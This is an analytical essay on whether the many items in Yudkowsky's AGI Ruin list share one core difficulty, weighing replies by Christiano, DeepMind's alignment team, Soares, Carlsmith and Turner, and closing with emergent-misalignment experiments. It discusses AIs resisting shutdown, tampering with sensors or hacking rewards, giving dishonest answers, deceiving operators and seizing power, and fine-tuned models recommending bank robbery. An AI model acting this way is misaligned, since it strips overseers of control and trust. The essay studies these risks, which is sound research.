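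The most likely shared premise is gradual growth. Disagreement 10 is a direct denial that sharp jumps in capability are likely, and several others depend on it:

- By the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier AIs will have killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced research (2).
- Training rewards impressive work, so an AI can't keep its abilities hidden, and something slightly less impressive will come first (3).
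- AIs will get better at improving themselves bit by bit (4).
- They will greatly accelerate alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous (7).
- They will learn small tasks with quick feedback and combine them in large projects, which will involve many humans at first (15).

We can also apply the removal test to Christiano's reply by supposing that AI went directly from weak systems to one that could kill everyone, with nothing useful in between.

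| Effect of an abrupt jump | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Mostly fail | 2, 3, 4, 7, 9, 10 |
| Lose some force | 1, 5, 15, 16, 18, 21, 22, 25 |
| Keep most of their force | 6, 8, 11–14, 17, 19, 20, 23, 24, 26, 27 |

Disagreement 1 would still hold logically, because having a single critical try would not make earlier experiments useless. But those experiments would involve systems much less like the dangerous one. In disagreement 5, Christiano says aligned AIs could reduce the risk without any single pivotal act, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger and using up resources that an unaligned AI could have used to grow explosively. They could do this only if they arrived before the unaligned AI. His breeding comparison (18) also depends on there being many generations between the first friendly AI and the most powerful one.

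Some placements could go either way. Disagreement 25 is that AIs could become superhuman at research before they do at manipulating people, especially if developers train them mainly for research. An AI whose capabilities jumped far enough might acquire both abilities at once, although its training could still make it better at one.

About half the disagreements therefore depend to some extent on gradual growth. Six of the thirteen that don't (8, 11, 12, 17, 26 and 27) criticise Yudkowsky's reasoning or his understanding of how research works. These six are reasons to distrust his confidence, but they don't describe a way to survive. The other seven are more varied. Disagreement 6, for example, is that governments would notice and strongly oppose an AI developer trying to gain overwhelming power, a claim that doesn't depend on how AI systems learn.

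The premise that researchers can learn before the critical try is only partly separate from the premise that AI grows gradually. Disagreements 13 and 14, on failed techniques and on understanding networks, could still hold if AI jumped abruptly, because researchers can improve their tools while AI is still weak. Disagreements 1 and 16 depend more on gradual growth because they require that weak systems be informative about strong ones.

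### Gradual growth can still be fast

Gradual growth does not necessarily give people much time. Christiano himself thinks there may be only months between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognisable. In the comments, he guesses a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. A commenter who expects it sooner replies that if Christiano put the chance by 2030 at 50%, most of his disagreements wouldn't change, but he should expect faster growth, less competent governments, less progress on alignment and a significantly higher chance of doom.

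Another commenter expects the danger to come from AI that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan, rather than from language models. An out-of-control AGI might appear only a couple of years after this type of AI becomes the centre of attention, or even immediately, if the approach performs poorly until its developers fix the last few problems. The dangerous kind could therefore appear abruptly even if AI as a whole improved gradually.

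The reviewer gives a mathematical version of this worry. Christiano had previously modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, in which the rate of growth is proportional to the square of current ability:

*dx/dt* = *kx*², so *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*))

Here *x* is ability, *t* is time and *k* measures how effectively AI improves itself. The curve is smooth but becomes infinite at time *T*. The reviewer imagines two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in mundane ways and another for AI designed to improve itself. At any time, progress follows whichever curve is higher.

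Suppose the first curve has *k* = 1 and *T* = 20 years, and the second has *k* = 4 and *T* = 11 years. The specialised AI starts out weaker but catches up in year 8. Ability doesn't jump then, but it starts growing four times as fast, and the time left falls from 12 years to 3. Researchers who extrapolated carefully from the first eight years would be badly wrong about the next three. Real progress won't reach infinity, and nobody knows whether a second curve exists, but the model shows that smooth growth in ability doesn't guarantee a predictable schedule.

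Christiano may have become less confident about the schedule. A commenter on the 2026 reappraisal reports that Christiano said he now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy taking four years to double before it first doubles in one year. The report is second-hand, and the definition concerns economic output, which could lag behind steadily improving AI. Still, it suggests that even Christiano would not treat every version of gradual growth as a safe premise.

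### A pessimist who rejects parts of the list

The reviewer traces Christiano's disagreements to three main sources. Takeoff speed explains several of them, including 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10. Confidence in methods close to current ones explains 13–15, 17–20 and 24. Complaints about Yudkowsky's overconfidence explain 8–14, 20, 22, 23 and 26. These groups overlap heavily, but the reviewer, who was looking for what generates the disagreements, does not find a single source.

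On takeoff, the reviewer thinks current algorithms lack several key human abilities, and that adding them will probably produce spurts of progress. Adding them could also take a long time, so the reviewer expects AGI later than Christiano or Yudkowsky do.

In disagreement 20, Christiano thinks there may be something like a 50-50 chance that training AIs to imitate human thought will be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. The reviewer objects that imitation wastes effort, because a model that predicts human text is scored on British or American spelling as well as on whether an answer is correct. An AI trained directly to get the right answer could succeed with far fewer resources. Developers can start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning to make the model more powerful, as they were already doing when the reviewer wrote. But the result is no longer just a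 simulation of people, so the usual problems of outer and inner alignment return.

Yudkowsky says in the comments on Christiano's post that imitation can certainly produce powerful systems. He thinks that in the limit it produces a powerful optimiser that works out how to imitate people but may have a different goal of its own. Christiano asks whether that would happen before or after AIs became superhuman. The language models of 2022 seemed to solve problems because they imitated people solving problems, and he regards each stronger system that works this way as weak evidence for "after". Both accept that this dangerous kind of optimiser could appear, so the usefulness of imitation depends on when it does.

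The reviewer and Christiano also agree that nobody understands how deep networks generalise. Christiano concludes from this that Yudkowsky cannot justify his confidence. The reviewer replies that ignorance should make people more worried, because if engineers forget something important when they design a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to become more fuel-efficient.

This argument is persuasive if only a narrow range of AI goals would be good for people. If a rough wish to help were enough, unknown factors might still do harm, but the comparison with a rocket would be weaker. The disagreement is then again about how accurate an AI's goals have to be, which also divides people who argue about whether alignment generalises.

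The reviewer disagrees with parts of Yudkowsky's list. They prefer to talk about building an AI defence system against unaligned AI, because they think the term "pivotal act" assumes too much about what that system has to do. Yudkowsky's example of burning GPUs also assumes a corrigible AI, but the reviewer thinks teaching an AI human values is more promising. They agree with Christiano that MIRI's failures do not show that a problem is unsolvable. Someone can therefore think alignment is very hard and still reject item 6 and favour teaching human values, the route in item 24 that many other researchers have given up on.

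### What DeepMind's alignment team thought

In a post of 12 August 2022, eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on all 43 items. They emphasised that they were not speaking for the company or for everyone on the team. Their ratings ranged from agree to disagree. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) includes the post in a collection of the team's work.

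The table below sorts the items they picked out as most agreed with, most rejected or most controversial into the nine groups identified earlier. It leaves out 12 technical items that they did not pick out.

| Group | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most controversial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race and the pivotal act | 8 | 6 | 4, 5, 7, 9, 30 |
| The single try and the move to danger | 14 | – | 13, 15 |
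| Installing an inner goal | 16 | – | 17 |
| The reward signal | 18 | – | – |
| Capabilities and alignment | – | – | 21, 22 |
| Two routes to a safe AGI | 23 | 24 | – |
| Superhuman power | 1, 2 | – | – |
| Seeing inside and checking | 28 | – | 32, 33 |
| Containing AIs | 36 | – | 35 |

The items about the race are the most contested. These respondents wanted to end the period of acute risk, but some objected to the idea that a few people would have to do it in one discrete action. Some thought narrow AI could help humans cooperate, or that agreement among Western laboratories might provide enough time. One respondent thought an AGI would be more useful for explaining the risks or helping to design better regulation.

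Their comments also provide some evidence that the items depend on one another. One person accepted item 5 assuming item 4 was true, and others accepted items 8 and 9 only if item 5 was true. Several accepted item 7 or 9 only if "pivotal act" meant a powerful action that immediately changed the whole situation. Someone mostly disagreed with item 12 because it relies on the sharp left turn, which they thought unlikely.

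Among items that don't concern the race, though, closely related ones got different responses. Item 16 was among the most accepted, but respondents were divided about item 17, its more general version, partly because some expected better tools for understanding networks to help. Respondents largely agreed that corrigibility conflicts with planning purely by consequences (item 23), but several thought developers could avoid building an AI that plans that way, so they did not rule out a corrigible AI.

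The respondents also disagreed about item 21, the proposed core of the whole problem. One mostly agreed that capabilities would generalise further than alignment by default, but was hopeful because humans can extend their values to new situations. Another thought that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core of alignment, contrary to item 22.

The published tables can't show whether the same people rejected all the items about the race. The team sorted the ratings in each row from agreement to disagreement, so a column does not represent one person. The four people who doubted one item might be the same four who doubted the next, or the other four. Publishing the ratings by respondent would provide much better evidence about whether the rejections cluster.

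Respondents also often agreed with a statement but thought its implications were less serious than Yudkowsky did. The ratings combine these two judgments, and the team later thought it should have scored them separately. For example, several people agreed with item 26, that detecting a murderous plan does not show how to build a safe, stronger AI. One added that clear proof of such a plan in an existing prototype would still massively change the discussion among researchers, laboratories and governments. That would make item 26 much less discouraging, because people might respond by stopping.

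Vika later wrote that she had not repeated the survey but expected the answers to have stayed the same or moved towards disagreement. She had become somewhat more optimistic about international cooperation, and she thought that, given their level of ability, the models of that time showed surprisingly little tendency to pursue outcomes, which is relevant to item 23. She had hoped that other organisations would run the survey, but none appeared to have done so.

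### How independent are the replies?

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, commented that he would have actively agreed with almost all of Christiano's post even if he hadn't known who wrote it. He noted exceptions or doubts about seven of the 46 points, leaving aside claims about Yudkowsky's thinking. He was unsure whether an AI would learn to predict the world rather than simply becoming nice, and unsure what would happen if people bred humans for corrigibility. He had no confident opinion about the analogy with primate evolution.

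Shah also read item 11 differently from Christiano, who had answered it by describing large projects made from small, safe tasks. Shah took Yudkowsky to be arguing that an AI trained on weak tasks either remains too weak to build nanotechnology or learns the general core of intelligence and kills you when you ask it to build some. On this reading, Christiano's answer works only if an AI can become good enough at the project without acquiring that core, so disagreement 15 depends partly on item 22.

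Christiano had written that AIs might make human alignment researchers obsolete before the AIs understood the world better than people do. After Shah pointed out that this was a high bar, Christiano agreed that his claim was wrong, though he still expected AIs to contribute a lot.

Another commenter privately wrote a list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post appeared, and later compared it with Christiano's. The lists shared eleven points, including the distinction between a critical try and earlier experiments, doubts about pivotal acts and fast takeoff, and hopes for AI debate. The commenter also thought some businesses would have to solve alignment problems before they could sell their products, since nobody can use a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. This contradicts Christiano's expectation that valuable products will arrive without progress on alignment.

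That overlap is better evidence than agreement expressed after reading Christiano's list, because the commenter wrote theirs first. The evidence is still limited, since people in the same field read the same papers and discuss the same proposals. The DeepMind responses are less independent, because some cite Christiano's disagreements by number. Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had kept the list private, and worried that people were waiting for Christiano to disagree before disagreeing publicly themselves. If he was right, some of the apparent agreement among the replies is due to Christiano having spoken first.

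People who agree about individual claims can also differ in how confident they are. In *On AGI Ruin*, thezvi condenses Yudkowsky's argument into ten steps ending in doom, fully accepts five of them for practical purposes, and mostly accepts three others with less confidence. Another respondent, also replying item by item, agrees with most of the list but reports repeatedly hearing good reasons to think a claim more than 50% likely and none to think it nearly certain. As with the three claims that make up the sharp left turn, someone can find every step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

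Shah still takes an intermediate view. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says there is "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, but he thinks many arguments make it plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

A commenter on Christiano's post raises an objection to Yudkowsky's item 19 that has little to do with gradual growth. Item 19 says that nobody knows how to use rewards to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than about its sense data. The commenter notes that humans reliably come to care about dogs and other people, even though their genes can only supply fairly crude rewards. Physicists also still love their families after learning that everything consists of quantum amplitudes. The commenter concludes that some process must lead a mind to care about things beyond its senses.

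Someone replied that an AI has to care about things its developers have chosen, whereas human values can be anything. The commenter strongly disagreed with the second part, because parents can predict that their children will care about dogs rather than door hinges. The commenter then guessed that the other person meant developers must be able to steer an AI towards a goal of their choice, not just predict the result, and the other person confirmed this. The human example therefore counts against the strongest reading of item 19, but developers still have the problem in item 17 of how to install a particular goal.

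## Which other single cores have been proposed?

Some pessimists think most of the list comes from the difficulty of installing a chosen goal. Others start from the conflict between pursuing goals and accepting correction, from people's inability to find out what an AI knows, or from what happens when an AI optimizes an imperfect measure too hard. These ideas are alternatives to the sharp left turn as the core difficulty, but they overlap with it and with each other.

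### Pursuing goals and accepting correction

Yudkowsky argues in item 23 that corrigibility is "anti-natural" for an agent that chooses actions by their consequences. Suppose a robot values a delivered cup of coffee at 10 and being switched off at *s*. If *s* is below 10, the robot gains by keeping people away from the switch, and if *s* is above 10, it gains by provoking them into using it. At exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch. MIRI failed to find a formula that avoids this problem.

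Yudkowsky's comparison with getting an arithmetic system to answer 555 to 222 + 222 may overstate the conflict between capability and accepting shutdown. An agent can let people switch it off without making a factual error like 555. It only does badly at a goal that shutdown would frustrate. The comparison therefore works for an agent that already has such a goal, but it doesn't show that every capable agent must have one.

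Yudkowsky argued for something close to this in a 2021 dialogue with the researcher Richard Ngo. As Shah (2022) summarises his case, people will keep improving AI until they reach AGI, and then either the world ends or somebody uses it for a pivotal act first. Either way, the AGI has to produce plans that change large parts of the world. The simplest way to get such plans is to choose an outcome and search for actions that lead to it. For almost any outcome, that search will favour plans in which the AGI stays switched on.

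Ngo thought an AI might plan well towards goals that are properties of its plans, such as deference to a user, instead of outcomes in the world. Another hope was that narrower AIs could do alignment research without much dangerous planning. Shah summarized Yudkowsky as calling this plausible but unlikely, since "long lists of shallow heuristics" would probably never produce better research than people do. Yudkowsky corrected him and said it was "just not plausible". In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that did better alignment research than people would be dangerous because the work itself was so powerful.

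*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) defends a view close to Ngo's. An AI could check whether each action follows its instructions and refuse any that doesn't. Someone with a strict rule against lying would likewise refuse to lie now, even if they knew that refusing would lead them to tell five lies later. Such an AI would let people switch it off today, although this would stop it from following any instructions tomorrow.

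Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AIs will act as though they were maximising one consistent goal, because inconsistent agents lose out. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. Carlsmith replies that an agent with a rule against lying can have consistent preferences at any one moment. Its preferences change over time, because at each moment it cares about the lie it might tell then, but the theorems behind Yudkowsky's argument do not involve time. The size of the loss also matters, since people who want to be more successful usually gain more from a class in public speaking than from making their preferences immune to this kind of exploitation.

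Carlsmith still thinks there is a real conflict. Developers will want AIs that can, say, make money over ten years, and an AI that refuses to break the law will find this harder. As it looks for profit, it will then test every gap in the rules. An AI that must not lie may find a way to take over without technically lying. An AI that gives the rule too little weight will break it when the stakes are high enough, while one that gives it too much may become obsessed with the smallest chance of breaking it and be useless. Making the AI unsure what its operators want does not solve this either, because it could scan an operator's brain to find out and then stop deferring.

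A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that "corrigibility" originally meant an AI that wouldn't look for such gaps at all. The reader would prefer an AI whose planning aims to keep its operators in control. An AI with roughly this goal might improve its own understanding of the goal, since that would help its operators. But this proposal removes the conflict only if developers can give a powerful AI a goal of their choice.

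If an AI accepted correction however capable it became, its operators could fix many other mistakes. They could switch off an AI that had the wrong goal (item 16), or one whose goal had changed as its abilities grew (items 21 and 22), and train it again. This would come close to giving humanity the retries that Yudkowsky says it lacks. But operators would have to notice the mistake in time, and items 28 to 30 are reasons to think they might not.

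### Aiming a powerful mind at anything

Soares's example of an AI that fills the universe with diamond isolates the problem of aiming an AI. He uses the example to judge research proposals, in dialogues with imagined versions of the researchers who made them.

Soares imagines Owen Cotton-Barratt suggesting that we make AIs truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares concludes that anyone who could keep a powerful AI truthful would already have solved the diamond problem (getting an AI to maximize the amount of diamond), with a harder concept in place of diamond. Truthfulness is harder to define because diamond is just carbon atoms in a regular lattice, while a definition of truthfulness has to cover the operators' state of mind, what the AI may leave out, and which ways of translating its unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulation.

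Another imagined researcher argues that the target may be large, because nobody needs a subtle grasp of ethics to see that killing everyone is bad. Soares agrees that this may make corrigibility easier to aim for than human values in full, but replies that a large target doesn't show how to aim at anything, or how to tell where an AI is aimed after its abilities have grown rapidly. This is fair, but a larger target does help someone whose aim is poor, though how much depends on how poor the aim is.

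Soares distinguishes attempts to solve the problem from attempts to avoid it. Eric Drexler has proposed dividing the work among narrow AI services, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain an AGI, in which case the whole alignment problem remains.

Soares is more pleased with John Wentworth's idea that the world largely determines which concepts are useful to a mind. If so, people might learn to find a concept such as diamond inside an AI that thinks very differently from them, and direct the AI toward it. Soares doubts this will work but thinks it would address the real problem if it did.

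He also supports research on tools for seeing inside AIs, but thinks it would solve the aiming problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the AI's abilities had generalised, the AI's design would have to allow people to aim it, and the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding to do so.

These conditions suggest that aiming combines several problems. Developers have to find the right concept in an AI's mind, connect it to the AI's behaviour and keep it connected as the AI changes. Solving all of these would deal with items 16, 19, 21 and 22, and also with item 23 if "accepts correction" were a concept that developers could aim at. Developers would still need to choose a safe target, because they could aim perfectly at diamond. And since Soares thinks the aiming problem follows from the failure of alignment to generalise,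 this core partly restates his earlier one.

### Finding out what an AI knows

Christiano rejects much of Yudkowsky's list, but his research on eliciting latent knowledge suggests another core. In the example of the AI guard and the photograph, suppose the owner trains the guard by rewarding answers that turn out to be right. The guard could learn either to report what it knows or to predict what the owner would conclude from the camera feed. Both strategies give the same answers whenever the owner can check, but they give different answers when the photograph is in front of the camera and the owner can't check.

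In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano gives ten difficulties from his group's report on this problem. He doesn't say which of them overlap with the list, so the matches below are approximate.

| Difficulty | Closest items |
|---|---|
| An AI can tamper with the sensors that define its goal | 18, 19 |
| The tampering may use facts that people would never recognise, however long they studied the plan | 28, 30, 36 |
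| Opaque models may beat human-style science, so AIs will understand things that people don't | 30, 33 |
| An AI trained on human judgments learns people's mistakes | 20 |
| Even if the judgments contain no mistakes, the AI can reuse its model of a person to predict them | – |
| Even if it has no such model, learning what a person would say is simpler than translating its own concepts | – |
| Known training methods seem to reach only questions that people could answer with more computing power | – |
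| Nobody knows how to build training games in which honesty is reliably the easiest strategy | – |
| Some harmful actions have no visible consequences for years | 29 |
| Penalising slow answers may not favour honesty | – |

The last difficulty is that penalising slow answers may not make honesty the better strategy, even though the dishonest alternative, simulating a person, takes time. A trained AI may itself search for a method of answering, and the penalty then covers the search as well. Suppose it takes 100 seconds to find an honest method that answers in 1 second, and 20 seconds to find a dishonest one that answers in 5. The honest route takes 101 seconds and the dishonest one 25, so the penalty favours the dishonest method even though it is slower to answer.

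All ten difficulties obstruct a single task, getting an AI to say what it knows, but solving one of them would not solve the rest. Three of them form a chain in which Christiano supposes one difficulty is gone and then finds another. Yudkowsky does much the same in items 16, 18 and 20. So one well-defined problem can contain several obstacles that need separate solutions.

If developers could get honest answers to any question about what an AI knew, they could ask whether it had tampered with its sensors before they rewarded it. Items 18 and 31 would then lose most of their force. Item 25 would matter much less, and so would items 28 to 30, to the extent that the AI foresaw the consequences of its plans. But item 23 would remain a problem, because an AI could honestly report that it intended to resist shutdown.

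Soares's objection to this research again concerns a sudden gain in ability. He imagines the researcher Ryan Greenblatt arguing that if training can create an intelligent system, it should also be able to create a decoder for it. Soares replies that the decoder may stop understanding the AI after such a gain. If the decoder still understands the AI, it has itself become a powerful mind that developers have to keep honest. The problem is then once again how to build a truthful AI, which is a problem of aiming.

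Christiano expects gradual progress, which would give a decoder more time to keep up, but the decoder could still learn to predict what people would say.

### Pushing a proxy too hard

A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for what people want, as exam results stand in for understanding. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy stops being reliable once people aim for it directly. If that is the core of the alignment problem, AI is dangerous because it is so good at pursuing a target.

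In a small model, a plan's score is its true value plus an error:

*S* = *V* + *E*

Suppose *V* and *E* are independent, average zero and follow bell curves of the same width. A plan's expected true value is then half its score, so a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. An AI that searches harder will find plans with higher scores, and those plans will be better on average.

Now suppose that one plan in a million also gets a false bonus of 1,000, perhaps because it takes over the machine that does the scoring. An AI that considers 100 plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. An AI that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it, and nearly all of its score will be false. The proxy would have worked well in tests on the weaker AI.

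The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Carlsmith describes as a form of Goodhart's law. Two measures may agree over a limited range of options but disagree over a much larger one. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong measure may then be no better than a random option when judged by the right measure.

This idea explains items 18 to 20 and why some problems appear only in stronger systems (items 12 to 14). It also covers item 27, which is about seeing inside an AI, because a detector of bad thoughts is a proxy for the absence of bad thoughts. The idea therefore connects problems that seem unrelated at first. It can also describe human evolution, in which hunger and sexual desire served as proxies for passing on genes.

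However, a perfect measure would not solve items 16 and 17, because an AI trained on it might not adopt it as a goal. It would not solve item 23 either. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about as well to an AI with perfect long-term goals, which would take control because it could use the power well.

### When dividing the problem makes it harder

Alex Turner challenges the assumption that developers need a measure an AI can safely maximise. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticises the strategy of capturing what people want in a scoring rule, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about the score. Making a rule that stays correct however hard an AI optimises for it seems to him harder than the entire alignment problem. He also thinks it is unnecessary, because developers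 use the score to shape the network, which need not adopt the score as its goal.

A reward can be useful for teaching even if it would be a terrible goal. For example, parents might reward a child with sweets for sharing toys. This may help the child become a generous adult, though nobody would want the child to grow up caring only about sweets.

This affects the case for treating outer and inner alignment as separate problems, which depends on the fact that solving one leaves the other unsolved. Problems that are separable in this way can still arise only because of the strategy chosen. Suppose someone translates an English letter into French by way of Latin. Either of the two translations can go wrong while the other is perfect, but neither problem would exist if the person hadn't decided to use Latin.

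Another researcher gives an example in which progress on inner alignment makes alignment worse overall. If an AI learns to think more favourably of secretly hacking its own reward system, its predictions of reward become more accurate. By one standard its inner alignment has improved, but its developers strongly want to avoid this change.

Some people accept Turner's criticism but still divide the problem. One proposes specifying good rewards and then making sure that training produces adequate behaviour, without requiring the AI to adopt the reward as its goal. Another would accept parts harder than the original problem if each part resembled problems in mathematics or science, because established fields are good at coordinating work on very hard problems.

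Turner's approach also needs an account of which rewards produce which motives, and according to item 17, nobody has one. Giving up the perfect score removes one requirement, but Goodhart's law could still apply to whatever the AI learned to want. If training gave an AI rough versions of generosity and honesty, and the AI pursued them as hard as it could, those rough versions would be proxies too.

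### Shorter versions of the argument

Pessimists have since restated their case more briefly. MIRI's three-part preamble to the list is short mainly because it puts most of the items under one name, "alignment difficulty".

In April 2023, someone who had been citing the list to explain their worries set out ten basic reasons for them instead. Some have little to do with how AIs learn, such as that AGI may arrive soon, that the world isn't taking the risk seriously, and that complex safety-critical software usually goes wrong in ways its makers didn't expect.

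The most distinctive of the ten is about plans. The writer thinks that carrying out a plan chosen at random from all those that would succeed in inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain would very probably kill everyone, because plans for very hard tasks work better if they also gather resources and remove threats. On this view, the danger would come from the task rather than from anything odd about the mind that does it, which is much what Yudkowsky told Ngo.

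This assumes that training an AI is more like picking a random successful plan than like asking a civilisation of brilliant people for one. The writer argues that people's plans are safer because of complicated machinery in human brains that AIs do not share. But developers can reject plans that people can't follow, or that give the AI access to resources it doesn't need. They would then be selecting from the successful plans rather than drawing one at random, though whether the selection would be safe depends on how well people could judge the plans.

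The writer thinks the core concern fits in a tweet: AI will greatly exceed human ability in science, nobody is on track to know how to aim it, and AIs with unintended goals tend to seek control of all resources. But the writer also says that each of the ten difficulties could be addressed individually, and that the situation is dark because all ten occur together. The tweet's single argument therefore depends on several problems that people could work on separately.

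Yudkowsky and Soares gave their own restatement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *IABIED Book Review* quotes its central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

One reader finds three arguments in the book and thinks each is meant to be enough by itself:

- no alignment plan works even on paper
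- a plan that worked on paper would fail on the first critical try, as a new rocket engine usually explodes in its first full-scale test
- people will be racing one another and will not be careful.

The reader was responding to someone who had proposed building a collective of roughly human-level AIs. The proposer claimed only that the first two arguments together don't justify more than 90% confidence in failure. They didn't claim the plan was safe, and they accepted that it did nothing about the third argument. Another commenter thought the disagreement depended on whether "current techniques" includes what laboratories actually plan to do. If it does, a better plan that no laboratory intends to follow is not a counterexample.

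On this reading, the book describes no single core difficulty, because someone could solve the technical problem in theory and still face the engineering problem of making the solution work and the race to build AI.

### Carlsmith's objection to the book

Carlsmith reconstructs the central technical argument differently, as one chain:

1. Current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to score well in training.
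2. What these AIs want most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and get what it wants most.

He sees this as a version of an older argument, that an AI's goals must be exactly right because extreme optimisation makes small errors disastrous. Yudkowsky disagrees about the emphasis. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he says the book doesn't rely heavily on the older argument because present methods are too crude to get an AI's goals almost right, such as by producing an AI that cares about love and happiness but forgets music. He expects some of its goals to look roughly right in training but lead to something completely different outside it.

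Carlsmith accepts that AIs may well have strange motives, and that an AI controlling the future without human correction would need goals that were exactly right, or nearly so. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves more room for error. An image classifier can misidentify a specially altered picture that any human would get right, and still recognise cats reliably in ordinary use. Similarly, an AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some situations, but it won't necessarily try to seize power in the situations it actually meets.

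To illustrate this, he imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in certain other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and the difference leads it to do something catastrophic. He thinks the book mostly shows that an AI's motives won't generalise perfectly, which is a much weaker claim.

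Carlsmith also questions whether an AI with some ambition would act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many preferences will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI can always use more resources. Carlsmith replies that the AI might also be averse to the methods it would need, or to the risk of failing. These aversions would not matter if the AI could take over with almost no risk and without using methods it is averse to. Their argument therefore relies on the AI being far more powerful than people (items 1 and 2).

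One reader defends the book by arguing that good behaviour in new situations is weak evidence about a very smart AI, because an AI that cared only about reward would work well while its operators could control it and stop once it could escape. The reader adds that, on the book's view of AI, nobody should be surprised that current models are mostly nice. Carlsmith had complained that pessimists learn from AI's bad behaviour but not from its good behaviour. The reader replies that Yudkowsky and Soares did not become much more pessimistic after the bad behaviour either.

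This reply is coherent, but it introduces an AI that behaves well only because it is under control. Carlsmith had set that case aside as a separate problem, and he agrees that strange motives would make it harder to predict how an AI will generalise. The book's single chain of argument leaves out particular items on the list, such as deception (31), the move to dangerous conditions (10) and the conflict with correction (23), but it still needs them to show that strange motives would lead to catastrophe.

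Carlsmith still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down chances to take power. If people have to rely on early systems in this way, he wants them to move quickly to a better arrangement. He wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI developer Anthropic and was speaking only for himself.

### Why several cores fit the same list

Applying the removal test to each proposal gives different but overlapping results.

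| Suppose developers had | Items that lose most of their force | Items that keep their force |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that always accepts correction | 23, and 16, 21 and 22 if operators notice in time | 4–7, 25, 28–30 |
| The ability to aim an AI at any concept | 16, 19, 21, 22, and 23 if they choose a safe target | 4–7 |
| Honest answers about whatever an AI knows | 18, 25, 31, and much of 28–30 | 4–7, 21–23, 26 |
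| A measure that no AI can exploit | 18–20 | 4–7, 16, 17, 21–23, 25 |

Solving any one of these proposed core problems would not by itself end the race to build AGI, so a single technical core could account for at most the list's technical items.

How much the proposed cores overlap depends partly on how much each imagined solution includes. "Aim an AI at any concept" covers the most problems because it assumes the most. Developers who could do this could aim an AI at honesty to get honest answers, or at accepting correction to get a corrigible AI. The solution's wide coverage is therefore weak evidence that difficulty with aiming causes the other problems.

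Some overlap has a better explanation. A catastrophe might happen only if the AI has a bad goal, its operators don't know, and the AI resists when they find out. Better aiming would prevent the bad goal, honest answers from the AI would reveal it to the operators, and corrigibility would prevent the resistance. Any one of these would prevent the catastrophe, even if the three problems had nothing else in common.

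Progress on one problem could also help with another, even if the two don't share a cause. If developers could get honest answers from an AI, they could ask whether it had exploited their measure and use what they learned to build a much better one. An AI that accepted correction would give them more attempts at aiming it at the intended goal.

These explanations lead to different predictions about partial success. If all the problems have one cause, an AI that becomes more honest should usually also become more willing to accept correction, even when nobody trains it to. If they are separate conditions for the same disaster, developers should sometimes find an AI that answers every question truthfully but would not let them switch it off, and says so when asked.

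## Do failures in current models come and go together?

The most informative way to test whether failures share a cause is to produce or fix one and measure whether the others change. Finding several faults in the same model is much weaker evidence, because the model might flatter people and invent facts for unrelated reasons.

The two views predict different results:

| Experiment | One shared cause | Separate problems |
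|---|---|---|
| Train a model into one failure | Others appear, though nobody trained them | Others stay rare |
| Train one failure away | Others become rarer too | Others stay the same or get worse |
| Block the suspected cause before the bad training | No failures appear | Some appear anyway |
| Compare many models | The same models do worst on every test | Different models do worst on different tests |

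These experiments need a comparison model that has had the same amount of harmless training, because almost any extra training can damage a model. A model that refuses every request will also pass many safety tests at once, even if the original failures had different causes. And failures that need separate fixes may still have had the same origin.

### From insecure code to robbing banks

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley's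 team had preregistered.

Betley's team also trained a model on the same kind of code in conversations where the user wanted it for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

Training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on one field at a time. Bad advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, but good advice in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

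Reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though the model never saw examples of bad answers and only received a score for each answer it gave. A score contains very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had some representation of being broadly bad, which training only had to strengthen.

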